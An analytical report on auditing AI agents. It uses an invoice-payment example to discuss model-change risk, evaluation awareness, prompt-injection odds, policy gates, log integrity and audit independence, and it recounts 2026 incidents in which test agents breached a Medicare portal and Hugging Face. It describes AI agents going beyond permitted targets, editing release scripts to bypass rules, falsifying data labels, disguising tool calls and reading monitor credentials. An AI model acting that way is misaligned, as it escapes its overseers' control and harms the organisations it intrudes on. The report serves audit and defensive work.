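So a newer model may be safer on most measures and much worse on one. Even in OpenAI's replayed tasks, where flags fell overall, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials. A customer of the invoice vendor can't tell from last year's report whether a change of model will raise or lower the risk it cares about.

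The change would also be hard to notice by sampling. An auditor who read 60 of OpenAI's replayed tasks would have about an 8% chance of seeing a serious flag with Sol and about a 4% chance with Astra. Most auditors would see none with either model and conclude that nothing had changed.

Changes to the instructions can matter as much as changes to the model. A text on when to ask for approval cut Sol's unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, so a vendor that deleted such a text after testing would have a very different agent. AISI also tested the effect of adding one sentence, which said that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. In the ten scenarios where Astra had most often gone beyond its permitted targets in early testing, this reduced its attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Vendors can therefore improve an agent's behaviour by writing careful instructions, but a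 test of one version of the instructions is weak evidence about another.

A new model can change what the unchanged parts of a system do. In AISI's test, the program around the models answered every question with the same automatic message to proceed using its best judgement. The message made no difference with the two older models because they never asked for permission. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked in 82% of runs, and in 44% it treated the automatic message as permission. If the invoice vendor's program has a similar automatic reply, a test with an older model might never have triggered it.

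### Agents that notice the test

A test predicts an agent's behaviour only if the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. This is less certain when a model recognises signs of a test, which is called evaluation awareness. In OpenAI's replayed tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the cases where either model had expressed awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is reassuring, although a model might recognise a test without writing that down.

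Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, got higher figures in artificial settings. It tested a near-final version of Astra in six environments designed to tempt it into deception or sabotage. OpenAI reports that Astra expressed awareness in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. When Apollo let Astra reason for as long as possible, the figure was 50.6%.

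Even a large sample may prove little. In a simulated research task run by Apollo, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and in none of 20,000 further runs where the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. By the formula, zero failures in 20,000 runs gives an upper limit of about 0.015% on the failure rate. But Apollo does not consider low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about the model either way, because of the high awareness and the short testing period.

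Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Souly and colleagues think Astra may have carried out some of its attacks because it believed the targets were simulated, which may partly explain why it attacked more than earlier models. They still consider the behaviour concerning. Astra sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and some of the flaws it claimed to find in the simulation didn't exist. For example, it dismissed a file's fingerprint as fake because it had miscounted its 64 characters as 63.

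The invoice vendor's auditor can partly avoid this problem by examining calls the agent made while processing real invoices. If she instead sends test invoices from "Test Supplier 1", the agent may well recognise a test. The calls from real invoices are better evidence of normal behaviour, but they probably include few attacks.

### Inputs that an attacker chooses

A sample of last year's calls represents the emails that suppliers sent last year. An attacker's new email doesn't come from that population, so even a sample with no failures can't put an upper limit on how often the new email will work.

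Testing an agent with attacks helps, but a low failure rate per attempt may not be low enough. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of the prompt injections in an internal test. If each malicious email had a 0.21% chance of fooling the invoice agent, independently of the others, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 330 emails. A real attacker might need fewer because he can learn from each failure. Once he finds wording that works, he can send it to other customers of the same vendor, and the agent's failure rate can rise sharply from nearly zero in an afternoon.

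### When a tested gate makes the model's behaviour matter less

Supporters of policy gates have a good reply to much of this, which is that the customer doesn't need to predict the model if ordinary code decides which of its calls take effect. A gate that compares each payment's account number with the supplier records gives the same result for the same inputs. The auditor can therefore test each branch of the code with a few calls and check that nobody changed the code or its rules during the period. The 3/n limit doesn't apply to these tests because the auditor isn't estimating how often a random failure occurs.

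This works only if the gate is ordinary code. In OpenAI's coding tool, a second model reviews certain commands and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Such a reviewer can be useful, but it can make different mistakes from one run to the next or after an update, so the auditor has to sample its decisions as well as the agent's.

The gate must also be the only route to the payment system, and the agent must be unable to alter the gate. OpenAI's replayed tasks include failures of both kinds. In one, a rule allowed software releases only from reviewed code, and Astra edited the release script to make an exception. In another, the normal way to add users rejected Astra's request, and it added them directly to the database. These cases were rare, but a vendor that tested its gate only by sending it forbidden calls would have missed them.

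Test results for the barriers around the gate may also stop applying when the model changes. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network in which GPT-6 Astra gained administrative control in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The result shows that a barrier that held against one model may not hold against the next, so the invoice vendor should test its barriers again after a model upgrade, even if the gate's code is the same. It doesn't show that Astra could break out of a well-run vendor's network, because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security staff were there to respond, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended.

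If all these conditions hold, the auditor can reasonably say that the agent couldn't have prepared a payment to an account missing from the supplier records, but the gate doesn't support claims about anything its rules don't cover.

### What would settle the question

Vendors could settle much of this by publishing failure rates before and after they change an agent. OpenAI's comparison on replayed tasks is a good example because OpenAI gave both models the same tasks and published the number of tasks and flags. The invoice vendor could replay last month's invoices with the old and new models, with payments disabled, and count unneeded queries and wrong payments separately. It would need many invoices, because at the rates OpenAI found, 1,000 tasks would produce about one serious flag with either model, too few to tell the models apart.

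The vendor would then have to publish the rates from real work over the following months, measured the same way. Even a well-made replay can differ from real work. OpenAI had a model guess which of two versions of a task was the original, and it picked the replayed version 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell the difference.

If the rates in real work stayed close to the tested rates across many vendors and model changes, customers could reasonably rely on recent tests, and the argument would mostly be about how often to repeat them. If the rates often rose in ways that could not have been predicted from the tests, a customer would need evidence from the days on which it relied on the agent.

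## What an action log must capture and why anyone should trust it

A customer who wants evidence from the days it relied on the agent needs the action log, the stored record of what the agent did, on whose authority, to which data and with what result. People who favour runtime evidence rely heavily on this log. That is justified only if each entry has enough detail to judge the action and someone other than the vendor can check that the log is true and complete.

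### One entry, field by field

Suppose that on the morning of 14 October the invoice agent is processing an invoice from supplier 4471 and opens the customer's payroll file for September, which has nothing to do with the invoice. The agent uses the login of an accounts clerk, M. Keller. She also runs the payroll, so she has the right to open the file. An ordinary application log would contain something like this:

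```
2026-10-14 10:42:07 user=m.keller action=read file=/finance/payroll/2026-09.xlsx status=ok
```

A manager who reads this line will think Keller opened a file she opens every month. If the salaries later leak, she will be the first suspect.

A full entry for the same call could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Later question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Invoice agent 3.2, running for customer 118 | Did a person or an agent do this? |
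| Model | The exact version that the model's host reported for this call | Did the behaviour start with a change of model? |
| Instructions and tools | Instructions version 41, file reader version 1.8 | Had anyone edited them since the last test? |
| Delegated authority | M. Keller, delegation D-207, "process supplier invoices", valid to 31 December; account used: m.keller | Who let the agent act, and for what purpose? |
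| Parent task | Invoice 88213 from supplier 4471, step 6 | Did the task require this call? |
| Tool and arguments | Read file: /finance/payroll/2026-09.xlsx | What exactly did the agent request? |
| Data touched | Payroll, restricted; 212 employees; fingerprint of the file | Whose data did the agent see, and whom should the customer tell? |
| Policy and decision | Policy version 17, rule 6, "may read the finance folder"; allowed | Did the gate fail, or was the rule too loose? |
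| Result | Success; all 212 rows went to the model | Did the call take effect? |
| Time | Requested 10:42:07.318 UTC, completed 10:42:07.905 UTC | Was the delegation still valid, and what happened just before? |
| Writer and seal | The policy gate; its signature; fingerprint of the previous entry | Who wrote this, and has anyone changed it? |

Much of this is standard advice. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) lists similar fields from earlier compliance work, including who authorised the agent, how the data is classified and the outcome of the policy check. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), every record also carries a correlation identifier, a label shared by all the steps of one piece of work. Here, the invoice number is that identifier.

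The delegation and the parent task make the call suspicious. Keller had authorised the agent to process supplier invoices, which doesn't require a list of salaries. An investigator could then look up the other entries for invoice 88213. Step 5 might be the email with a hidden instruction, and step 7 would show whether the agent sent the salaries anywhere. The vendor can see from the policy field that rule 6 needs fixing. The gate applied the rule correctly, but the rule let the agent read the whole finance folder.

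Vendors can easily leave an action's arguments out of the log. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that the seven minimum audit fields in a draft internet standard on AI agent identity include the action an agent requested but not the arguments that determine its effect. A log that met only this minimum could show that the agent sent an email but not to whom.

The program should write each entry when the event happens. If it waits until the invoice is finished and crashes at step 7, the log will have no record of step 6. It should also record the calls that the gate refuses, since repeated refused attempts to open the payroll file are a warning sign. The model's explanation of why it tried to open the file may help an investigator, but it is only a self-report.

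A log can lose entries even when no one tampers with it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* reports that when two processes wrote to the same log at once, 9.66% of the records disappeared without an error message, and with eight processes, 31.32% did. At the lower rate, about 480 of the invoice agent's 5,000 daily calls would leave no entry. A vendor can detect the loss by having the gate assign each decision a sequential number and checking the log for missing numbers.

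The easiest improvement is to give the agent its own account and record Keller as the person who delegated the work. Then even the ordinary log line would begin with the agent's name.

### What a seal proves

Once the gate has written the payroll entry, the vendor has a motive to get rid of it. A tamper-evident log makes this risky. In a hash chain, the program computes a fingerprint of each entry together with the fingerprint of the entry before it:

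hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

H is a function for which nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same fingerprint. If someone edits the payroll entry, its fingerprint and every later one change.

Anyone who controls the whole log can still edit the entry and recompute the rest of the chain. A signature stops people who don't have the signing key, but the vendor usually has it. The vendor therefore also has to give another party a checkpoint, a copy of the latest fingerprint. Suppose it sends one to the customer every evening. If an engineer deletes the payroll entry on Thursday, the rebuilt chain won't match the fingerprint the customer received on Wednesday. If the engineer deletes it on Wednesday afternoon, before that day's checkpoint, the customer won't notice. More frequent checkpoints shorten the time available for such a deletion.

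*Auditable Agents* (2026) grades logs on their protection against tampering, with 0 for none, 1 for append-only, 2 for hash-chained and 3 for signed. Only two of the approaches it surveys had any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records, so a buyer shouldn't assume that a vendor's log has them.

A seal protects a log entry only after the program writes it, so it can't show that the entry was true or that the program logged every event. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a coding agent. They added a hash chain to the log kept by the program around the model, then made that program falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. All 28 logs passed the hash chain's verification.

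Logs can also be incomplete when nobody tampers with them. SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sends three in one reply, the program rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the model, logs were missing tool calls for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs. The missing calls had no effect because the program had rejected them, but an investigator looking for attempts at forbidden actions would not have seen them. Nothing in the log indicates that anything is missing.

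Reading a log more carefully doesn't help much in detecting alterations. Dai and colleagues made one careful change to each of 115 logs and asked AI models whether the logs had been altered. The model that best told them apart flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote of three, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals. When asked what had gone wrong in a run, the AI models named the fault in 74% to 91% of cases. A log can therefore be useful for debugging and still be poor evidence in a dispute with the party that wrote it.

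### A second record

To check that a log is complete, an auditor needs a second record that neither the agent nor the program around it writes. Dai and colleagues kept one at two points that no agent can avoid. One logger recorded all traffic between the program and the model, and the other recorded the processes the program started and the files it changed. They then compared this record with the agent's log. Anything missing from the agent's log was an omission, and anything found only there was invented or altered.

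This comparison worked far better than reading. With rules fixed before the runs, it found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs. An earlier test on other logs found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs with only the exceptions the researchers had named in advance. That number fell to one only after they added more exceptions.

Both loggers were necessary. In one experiment, the program changed a failed software test to a pass before showing the result to the model, so the record of model traffic contained the same false result as the log. The second logger had kept the test's original exit code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test failed.

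These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, under one operator. Nobody has shown that the method works as well for an agent that runs for months across several companies' systems. But accountants have long compared a company's books with its bank statements for the same reason, and the invoice vendor can use the file server's access log, the mail server's delivery log and the bank's list of payments as second records. If the file server recorded 61 reads by the agent on 14 October and the action log has 60, the action log is missing one.

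The comparison doesn't work if the agent uses Keller's login. The file server would then record her reads and the agent's under one name, and nobody could tell whether the extra read was hers.

A second record also misses any action that bypasses it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a log that seals its entries in batches. A reader can detect a missing batch but not a missing entry within one, and actions that bypass the recording gateway are not logged. The paper suggests hardware attestation for the gateway, which would make bypassing it harder but not impossible. Proof of Execution logs each action that goes through its components before the action takes effect, but it also misses actions that bypass them.

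Whoever stores the second record can also withhold part of it. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the systems an agent acts on issue signed receipts, which are kept in a log. If the customer asks for all receipts from 14 October, the log's operator could return ten of twenty, and each would pass every check. The customer can avoid this by downloading and searching the whole log, or by having the systems send their receipts to several independent logs.

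### The gap in Microsoft's Copilot log

Microsoft's audit log for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software, was incomplete in this way. Microsoft's documentation states that the log includes references to the files Copilot used to answer a person. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that on 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, who works at the security-training company, noticed that some of these references were missing. The log recorded Copilot's access to a file when he simply asked for a summary, but not when he asked for a summary without a link to the file.

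An employee about to join a competitor could have used this trick to read files without leaving a trace. It could also happen by accident, and Korman found it while testing a feature of his own company's product. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that Michael Bargury, who founded an AI start-up, had already shown the problem at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024.

Microsoft accepted the report, rated the flaw "important" and told Korman that a full fix would be out on 17 August. It didn't give the flaw a CVE number, the public identifier security teams use to track flaws, because it said customers didn't have to do anything. In a call on 14 August, it told him it had no plans to inform customers. These replies come from Korman's account, and he was clearly angry about how Microsoft had treated him. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) confirms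 the gap and the fix.

The audit log still had an entry for each conversation, but the entry lacked the file's name. A customer who checked that every Copilot conversation had an entry would therefore have found nothing wrong. A hash chain wouldn't have revealed the omission either, because nobody altered the entry after Copilot's software wrote it.

The customer also had little to compare the entry with. When Copilot reads a file for someone, the log records a Copilot interaction and no ordinary file access by that person. Korman thinks this is right, and it does avoid the problem with Keller's login. But the log then has only one entry for each access, so when that entry lacks the file's name, nothing in the log shows that the file was read.

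An auditor could easily have missed this flaw. To test the control "we log every file the assistant opens", an auditor might ask the assistant for a summary, look for the log entry, and find it. The flaw appeared only with a slightly different request, which an auditor would have had little reason to try.

The fix couldn't restore the missing names in older entries, and another gap followed. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, didn't log some administrative actions from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025. These actions concerned how people shared, published and authenticated agents, and the agents' logging settings. Microsoft fixed this by 5 October, but in March 2026 two of the four event types were again sometimes missing. A customer who tested the log in October couldn't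 have relied on that result in March.

### Six claims and the evidence they need

Even a complete log doesn't by itself settle what a vendor claims about its agent. Zhao argues that a claim can be audited only if people agree on four things before anyone looks at the records:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period covered
- the records needed, who writes them and whether the auditor can get them
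- the rule for deciding whether the claim is true

"Our agent is safe" is too vague to check. "A person approves every external email" is better, but it doesn't specify a period, a policy or a record. Zhao rewrites it for a fictional firm, limiting it to one month and one version of a policy: every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March fell within a permission that a person had approved beforehand, and the permission named the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. It is narrower than the earlier claim because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve several documents at once.

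The auditor can reach one of three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records establish at least one violation. It is supported only if there is evidence that the records captured every relevant action and that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

In Zhao's example, the only evidence for one email is a confirmation in the agent's chat window. The server that issues permissions has a complete log for the period and no matching permission, so this email contradicts the claim. The server's log for another email is lost, so the verdict on that email is undecidable. The mail server also shows a fourth email from the agent's account, although the agent's signed log contains only three and passes verification. People also use that account, so nobody can tell who sent the fourth email.

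Zhao proves that a vendor's own log can never support such a claim by itself. For any month in which the agent complied, there could be another that is identical except that the agent also sent one forbidden email, which the vendor left out of the log. The auditor would see the same records in both months, so if she accepted the claim for the first, she would also wrongly accept it for the second. A reliable auditor therefore can't accept it for either. Signing the log doesn't help, because the signed entries would be the same in both months.

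The proof assumes that a vendor may leave actions out of the log but never invents them. That assumption is generous, since Dai and colleagues easily made a program invent sentences. The result holds without it, because a log that could also contain invented actions would be even weaker support.

Zhao applies the method to six common claims:

| Claim | Evidence needed | What the evidence can't show |
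|---|---|---|
| The agent in use is the one we documented | Versions of the model, tools and controls in the records of each run, matching those in force | That documentation about the model also covers the controls around it |
| We log every external action | Each action with its arguments, compared in both directions with an independent record that every such action must reach | That no action avoided every recorded path |
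| A person approves everything the agent sends out | A permission that a person approved, covering the action and its arguments and valid when it ran | What the approver understood, or who is legally responsible |
| The agent follows policy P | The policy version in force, applied to the records of actions and approvals | Compliance with rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
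| Our logs are complete and tamper-proof | Signatures and a hash chain checked against a checkpoint that another party holds, plus a comparison with a record the agent doesn't write | That the log is tamper-proof, or that it includes events no second record covers |
| Our evaluation shows that the agent catches excessive permissions | The version tested, results for each data source against a trivial method, and a repeat of the test | That the result will hold in a new deployment |

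For the invoice vendor, the second, third and fifth claims require a record from someone outside the team that runs the agent. The vendor should also drop the word "tamper-proof", since it can show at most that people would notice tampering.

Zhao reran a test of methods that look for agents with more permissions than their task requires, using 1,187 agent configurations. A set of rules based on published security guidance scored 0.654 out of 1, on a measure that falls with both misses and false alarms. This was only slightly better than flagging every configuration, which scores 0.601. The rules' score also ranged from 0.411 to 0.961 depending on where the configurations came from. If a vendor published only the combined score, it would be accurate, but customers would learn little about how the rules would work on their own agents.

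Zhao didn't test the method on a real company, and the email case is invented. Agreeing on a policy, a period and a decision rule for every sentence in a vendor's marketing would also take a fair amount of work. But a customer can easily ask the most useful question, which is who writes the record that would prove a claim.

### Grading the audit itself

How much an audit is worth depends partly on how independent it is. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects and take the lowest as the overall grade.

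| | Who controls the auditor? | What AI components do the auditor and the agent share? | Who could have altered the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The operator reviews itself | The same model, tools and hosting | The agent, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | A different version of the model, but shared tools, safety filters or hosting | The operator or provider, because it controls the logs |
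| 2 | A separate organisation that the operator pays | A different model family, vendor and tools | Nobody unnoticed after the log has accepted an entry, because an outside party witnesses the log |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays the auditor | No shared AI model, and a separate route to the data | Nobody unnoticed even before that, unless the protected hardware fails |

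The middle column, which they call the substrate, matters because auditors increasingly use AI to review AI. A hidden instruction that fools the invoice agent will tend to fool a reviewer built on the same model. Suppose the agent and the reviewer each miss 10% of problems. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss a given problem 1% of the time. In general, if each misses a share p and their misses have a correlation ρ, both miss a problem with probability

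p² + ρp(1 − p)

To get a rough value for ρ, Ghanem and Al-Bander use an earlier finding that nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent ones. With n judges, the number of independent votes is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), so nine judges are worth two votes if ρ is about 0.44. About 5% of problems would then get past both the agent and the reviewer, five times as many as if their mistakes were independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that the number is only indicative, because those judges were rating text, not auditing.

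In a common arrangement, the invoice vendor hires an audit firm and gives it unsigned logs. Under the scheme, the firm gets 2 for control because it is a separate organisation but the vendor pays it, and the logs get 1. The grade for shared components depends on how the firm works. A person who repeats a check by hand gets 3 for that check. An AI reviewer gets at most 1 if the firm or the vendor won't disclose which model it uses, and 0 if it runs on the same model and tools as the agent. The audit therefore gets 1 overall at best, and 0 if the firm uses the vendor's own setup. Ghanem and Al-Bander provisionally suggest a minimum of 2 in all three respects for high-risk uses.

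The vendor could waste money by improving the wrong part of the audit. Having a regulator appoint the auditor would raise the first grade to 3 but leave the audit as a whole at 1. Signing the log and having an outside party witness it would raise the evidence grade to 2, and would also raise the audit as a whole to 2 if the reviewer shares little enough with the agent.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how often different audits would find faults. With a regulator's auditor, fully separate AI components and ordinary provider logs, the audit would find 86% to 100% of two kinds of fault and none of two others, one of which is an operator rewriting the log. They calculated these figures from values they chose, so the figures aren't evidence about real audits. The figure for log rewriting is zero because they assume that nobody can detect a rewritten log without tamper evidence. That assumption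 is fairly safe if the auditor has no other record.

A single grade can mislead, though. In the same calculation, an internal team with separate AI components and the best evidence gets a 1 overall, but in the worst case it finds more faults (51.6%) than an audit graded 2 in every respect (45.8%). Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades. A customer should look at each one separately, especially the grade for evidence.

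None of the grades shows how much of the agent's work the evidence covers. If the vendor's export tool stops at 100,000 entries, all of them may have valid signatures even though the payroll entry, number 100,001, is missing. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a real case in which a tool that fingerprinted web pages cut off 74 of them at its size limit. They ask that each important record come with a statement of whether the collection finished, what it was meant to cover and what was left out.

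### Privacy and retention

A detailed log can expose the data it records. If the entry for the payroll file included everything the agent read, it would contain 212 salaries, and anyone who could read the log could read them. A second record may add another copy. Zhao recommends that the second record keep only the fields needed to decide the claim, with limits on access and retention.

Microsoft made a similar choice. CIAOPS's *Copilot audit logs in Purview* (2026) explains that the standard audit log shows that a Copilot conversation took place and which files it accessed, but not what anyone wrote. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* says the text is left out deliberately, for privacy and security, and that investigators can collect prompts through a separate tool for legal and compliance work.

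The drawback is that an investigator who sees only the standard log can't find an instruction hidden in an email. The invoice vendor could put the email's text and the file's contents in a separate store with stricter access, and keep only their fingerprints in the log. It could delete the stored contents after a few months without breaking the hash chain. After that, the log would still prove that the agent opened that version of the payroll file, but nobody could recover the salaries from it.

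Someone who has the fingerprint of a bank account number can recover the number by computing the fingerprints of possible numbers until one matches. Adding a secret value to the number before computing its fingerprint prevents this, as long as the vendor keeps the secret separately from the fingerprints.

How long to keep the log depends on when people are likely to need it. If the vendor deletes entries after six months, an auditor who arrives at the end of a twelve-month SOC 2 period will find nothing from the first half of the year.

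### What the EU AI Act requires

Six months is also the general minimum in the EU AI Act. Article 12 requires that high-risk AI systems can automatically record events throughout their lifetime, to help people identify risks and major changes to the system, monitor it after sale and oversee its operation. Article 19 requires the provider to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the organisation using the system. Each duty covers only the logs that party controls, so an organisation with no copy of the provider's log has little to keep.

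These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, but an amendment in force since July moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, the date is now 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds that some systems already on the market will get a grace period.

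The invoice agent would probably not count as high-risk anyway. The Annex III uses include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and paying suppliers is none of these. If the customer let the same agent use the payroll file to help decide whom to promote, the agent could well fall under the employment category.

Even where the Act applies, it doesn't specify most of what an auditor would need. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that Article 12 doesn't require tamper-evident logs, and Zhao notes that it doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim or who should write them. An international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, reached its final draft stage in August 2026 and may add some of this detail. For an agent outside the high-risk categories, the vendor and the customer have to agree in their contract on the fields, the second record and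 the retention period.

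## Whether monitoring finds unauthorised access and data exposure in time

Even a complete log helps the invoice customer only once somebody reads it. The payroll entry from 14 October could still prove in December what the agent had opened, but by then the salaries may have been circulating for weeks. All three positions depend on monitoring. Defenders of the existing criteria expect the monitoring that CC7.2 requires to detect what the access controls let through. People who want agent-specific requirements would have outsiders test the monitoring, and people who favour runtime evidence need it wherever the policy gate has no suitable rule.

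How quickly an alert must arrive depends on the harm. An alert about a wrong payment must arrive before the bank sends the money, and one about a stolen password before someone uses it. Once someone has read salary data without authorisation, an alert can only help the customer limit its spread and identify whom to warn.

Several incidents from 2026 show how long it can take to discover unauthorised access or data exposure. The most serious involved AI developers' own agents, several of which were being tested, so these cases are better evidence about detection than about how often a customer's agent will misbehave.

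### An agent in the Medicare statistics portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Its task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned to the portal and got around the refusals it met there.

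OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or credentials. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the data included aggregate health statistics, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

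Nobody noticed the agent's access to the government health portal at the time. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation will examine why its own systems failed to detect it. OpenAI found the access in August while reviewing billions of past evaluation and training runs. It had started that review after its agents attacked another company in July, and might not have looked otherwise. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August, 54 days after the access.

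Telling the people affected took another 30 days. On 10 September, 84 days after the access, OpenAI emailed an inbox where Services Australia collects security tips from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. The invoice customer can avoid some of this delay if its contract names a person the vendor must call and sets a deadline for the call.

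An attestation report on OpenAI would probably not have revealed the problem, because an internal research agent can easily fall outside the system description. Services Australia also had no reason to ask for one, because it hadn't bought the agent. A report on the portal would have been more useful, since an auditor could have checked whether anyone would notice an unexpected new file on the server.

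### Alerts before the Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI describes the breach in a technical report. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test in an environment that should have kept them off the internet, and they were looking for material that would help them pass. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one. They also obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest.

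Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, so it probably detected the attack on the day it began. Its security team then had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The Record reports that the team tried to use leading AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work. The agents gained administrator control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, so a team that reviewed its alerts once a day could have seen the first one after the agents had taken control.

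OpenAI took longer to recognise its own agents, although it had their transcripts. Willison writes that when Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, OpenAI asked whether it was itself affected. On 19 July, OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems and found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' material. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, learned that Hugging Face already had, and realised that this was the same incident.

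OpenAI had received warnings weeks earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, a second alert led them to an internal server that agents had taken over. They shut it down, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the server's developer. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

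The monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the people who read it underestimated it. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. An auditor who followed this alert under CC7.2 would have found that staff had investigated it and reached a decision. The auditor could well have judged the control effective, because the decision looks wrong only in hindsight.

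The agents also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). This doesn't mean the agents switched the sensors off, but the invoice vendor should still keep its monitor's credentials where the agent can't reach them, and the payment credential behind the gate.

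### What it took to reconstruct the attack

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, concludes in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Three investigators reached this conclusion in six days at OpenAI's offices, using about $400,000 worth of AI processing that OpenAI provided free.

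They needed both the messages from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't recover those with the time and computing power available, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI did find exact times. At the invoice vendor, missing action times would make it hard to tell whether the agent opened the payroll file before or after it read a suspicious email.

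To find out how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some transcripts had lost parts when the agents' working environments restarted, and others seemed to end early.

Parts of the record were also false. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had deliberately made a tool call look like a different one, though METR found only small, easily spotted experiments of this kind. METR also thinks it unlikely that agents altered the message board in any important way. It can't rule this out, because agents had gained administrator rights over the underlying servers by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board.

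The transcripts were too long to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and described other agents' behaviour too charitably. Their main findings are still credible because they could compare the two sets of records. An invoice customer investigating a leak would usually have only the vendor's log.

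### Anthropic's tests, and what carries over to customers

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest of them in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The disclosure came 91 to 120 days after the earliest test. This is an upper limit on how long Anthropic took to notice, since it may have known sooner. Axios reports that Meta made a similar disclosure in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. One discovered incident may have led several companies to search their records for others.

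These cases don't show that the invoice agent is likely to break into other companies. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure what its models could do, and the task was to find and exploit security flaws. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually the ones given those tasks. OpenAI says its production guardrails would have recognised the behaviour as unsafe. That is plausible, but METR's investigation didn't cover whether safeguards work.

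The Medicare case is closer to ordinary use because the agent was answering a research question and nobody had asked it to hack anything. But the agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and an invoice agent with access to three systems has far fewer opportunities for unauthorised access than an agent that can browse the web.

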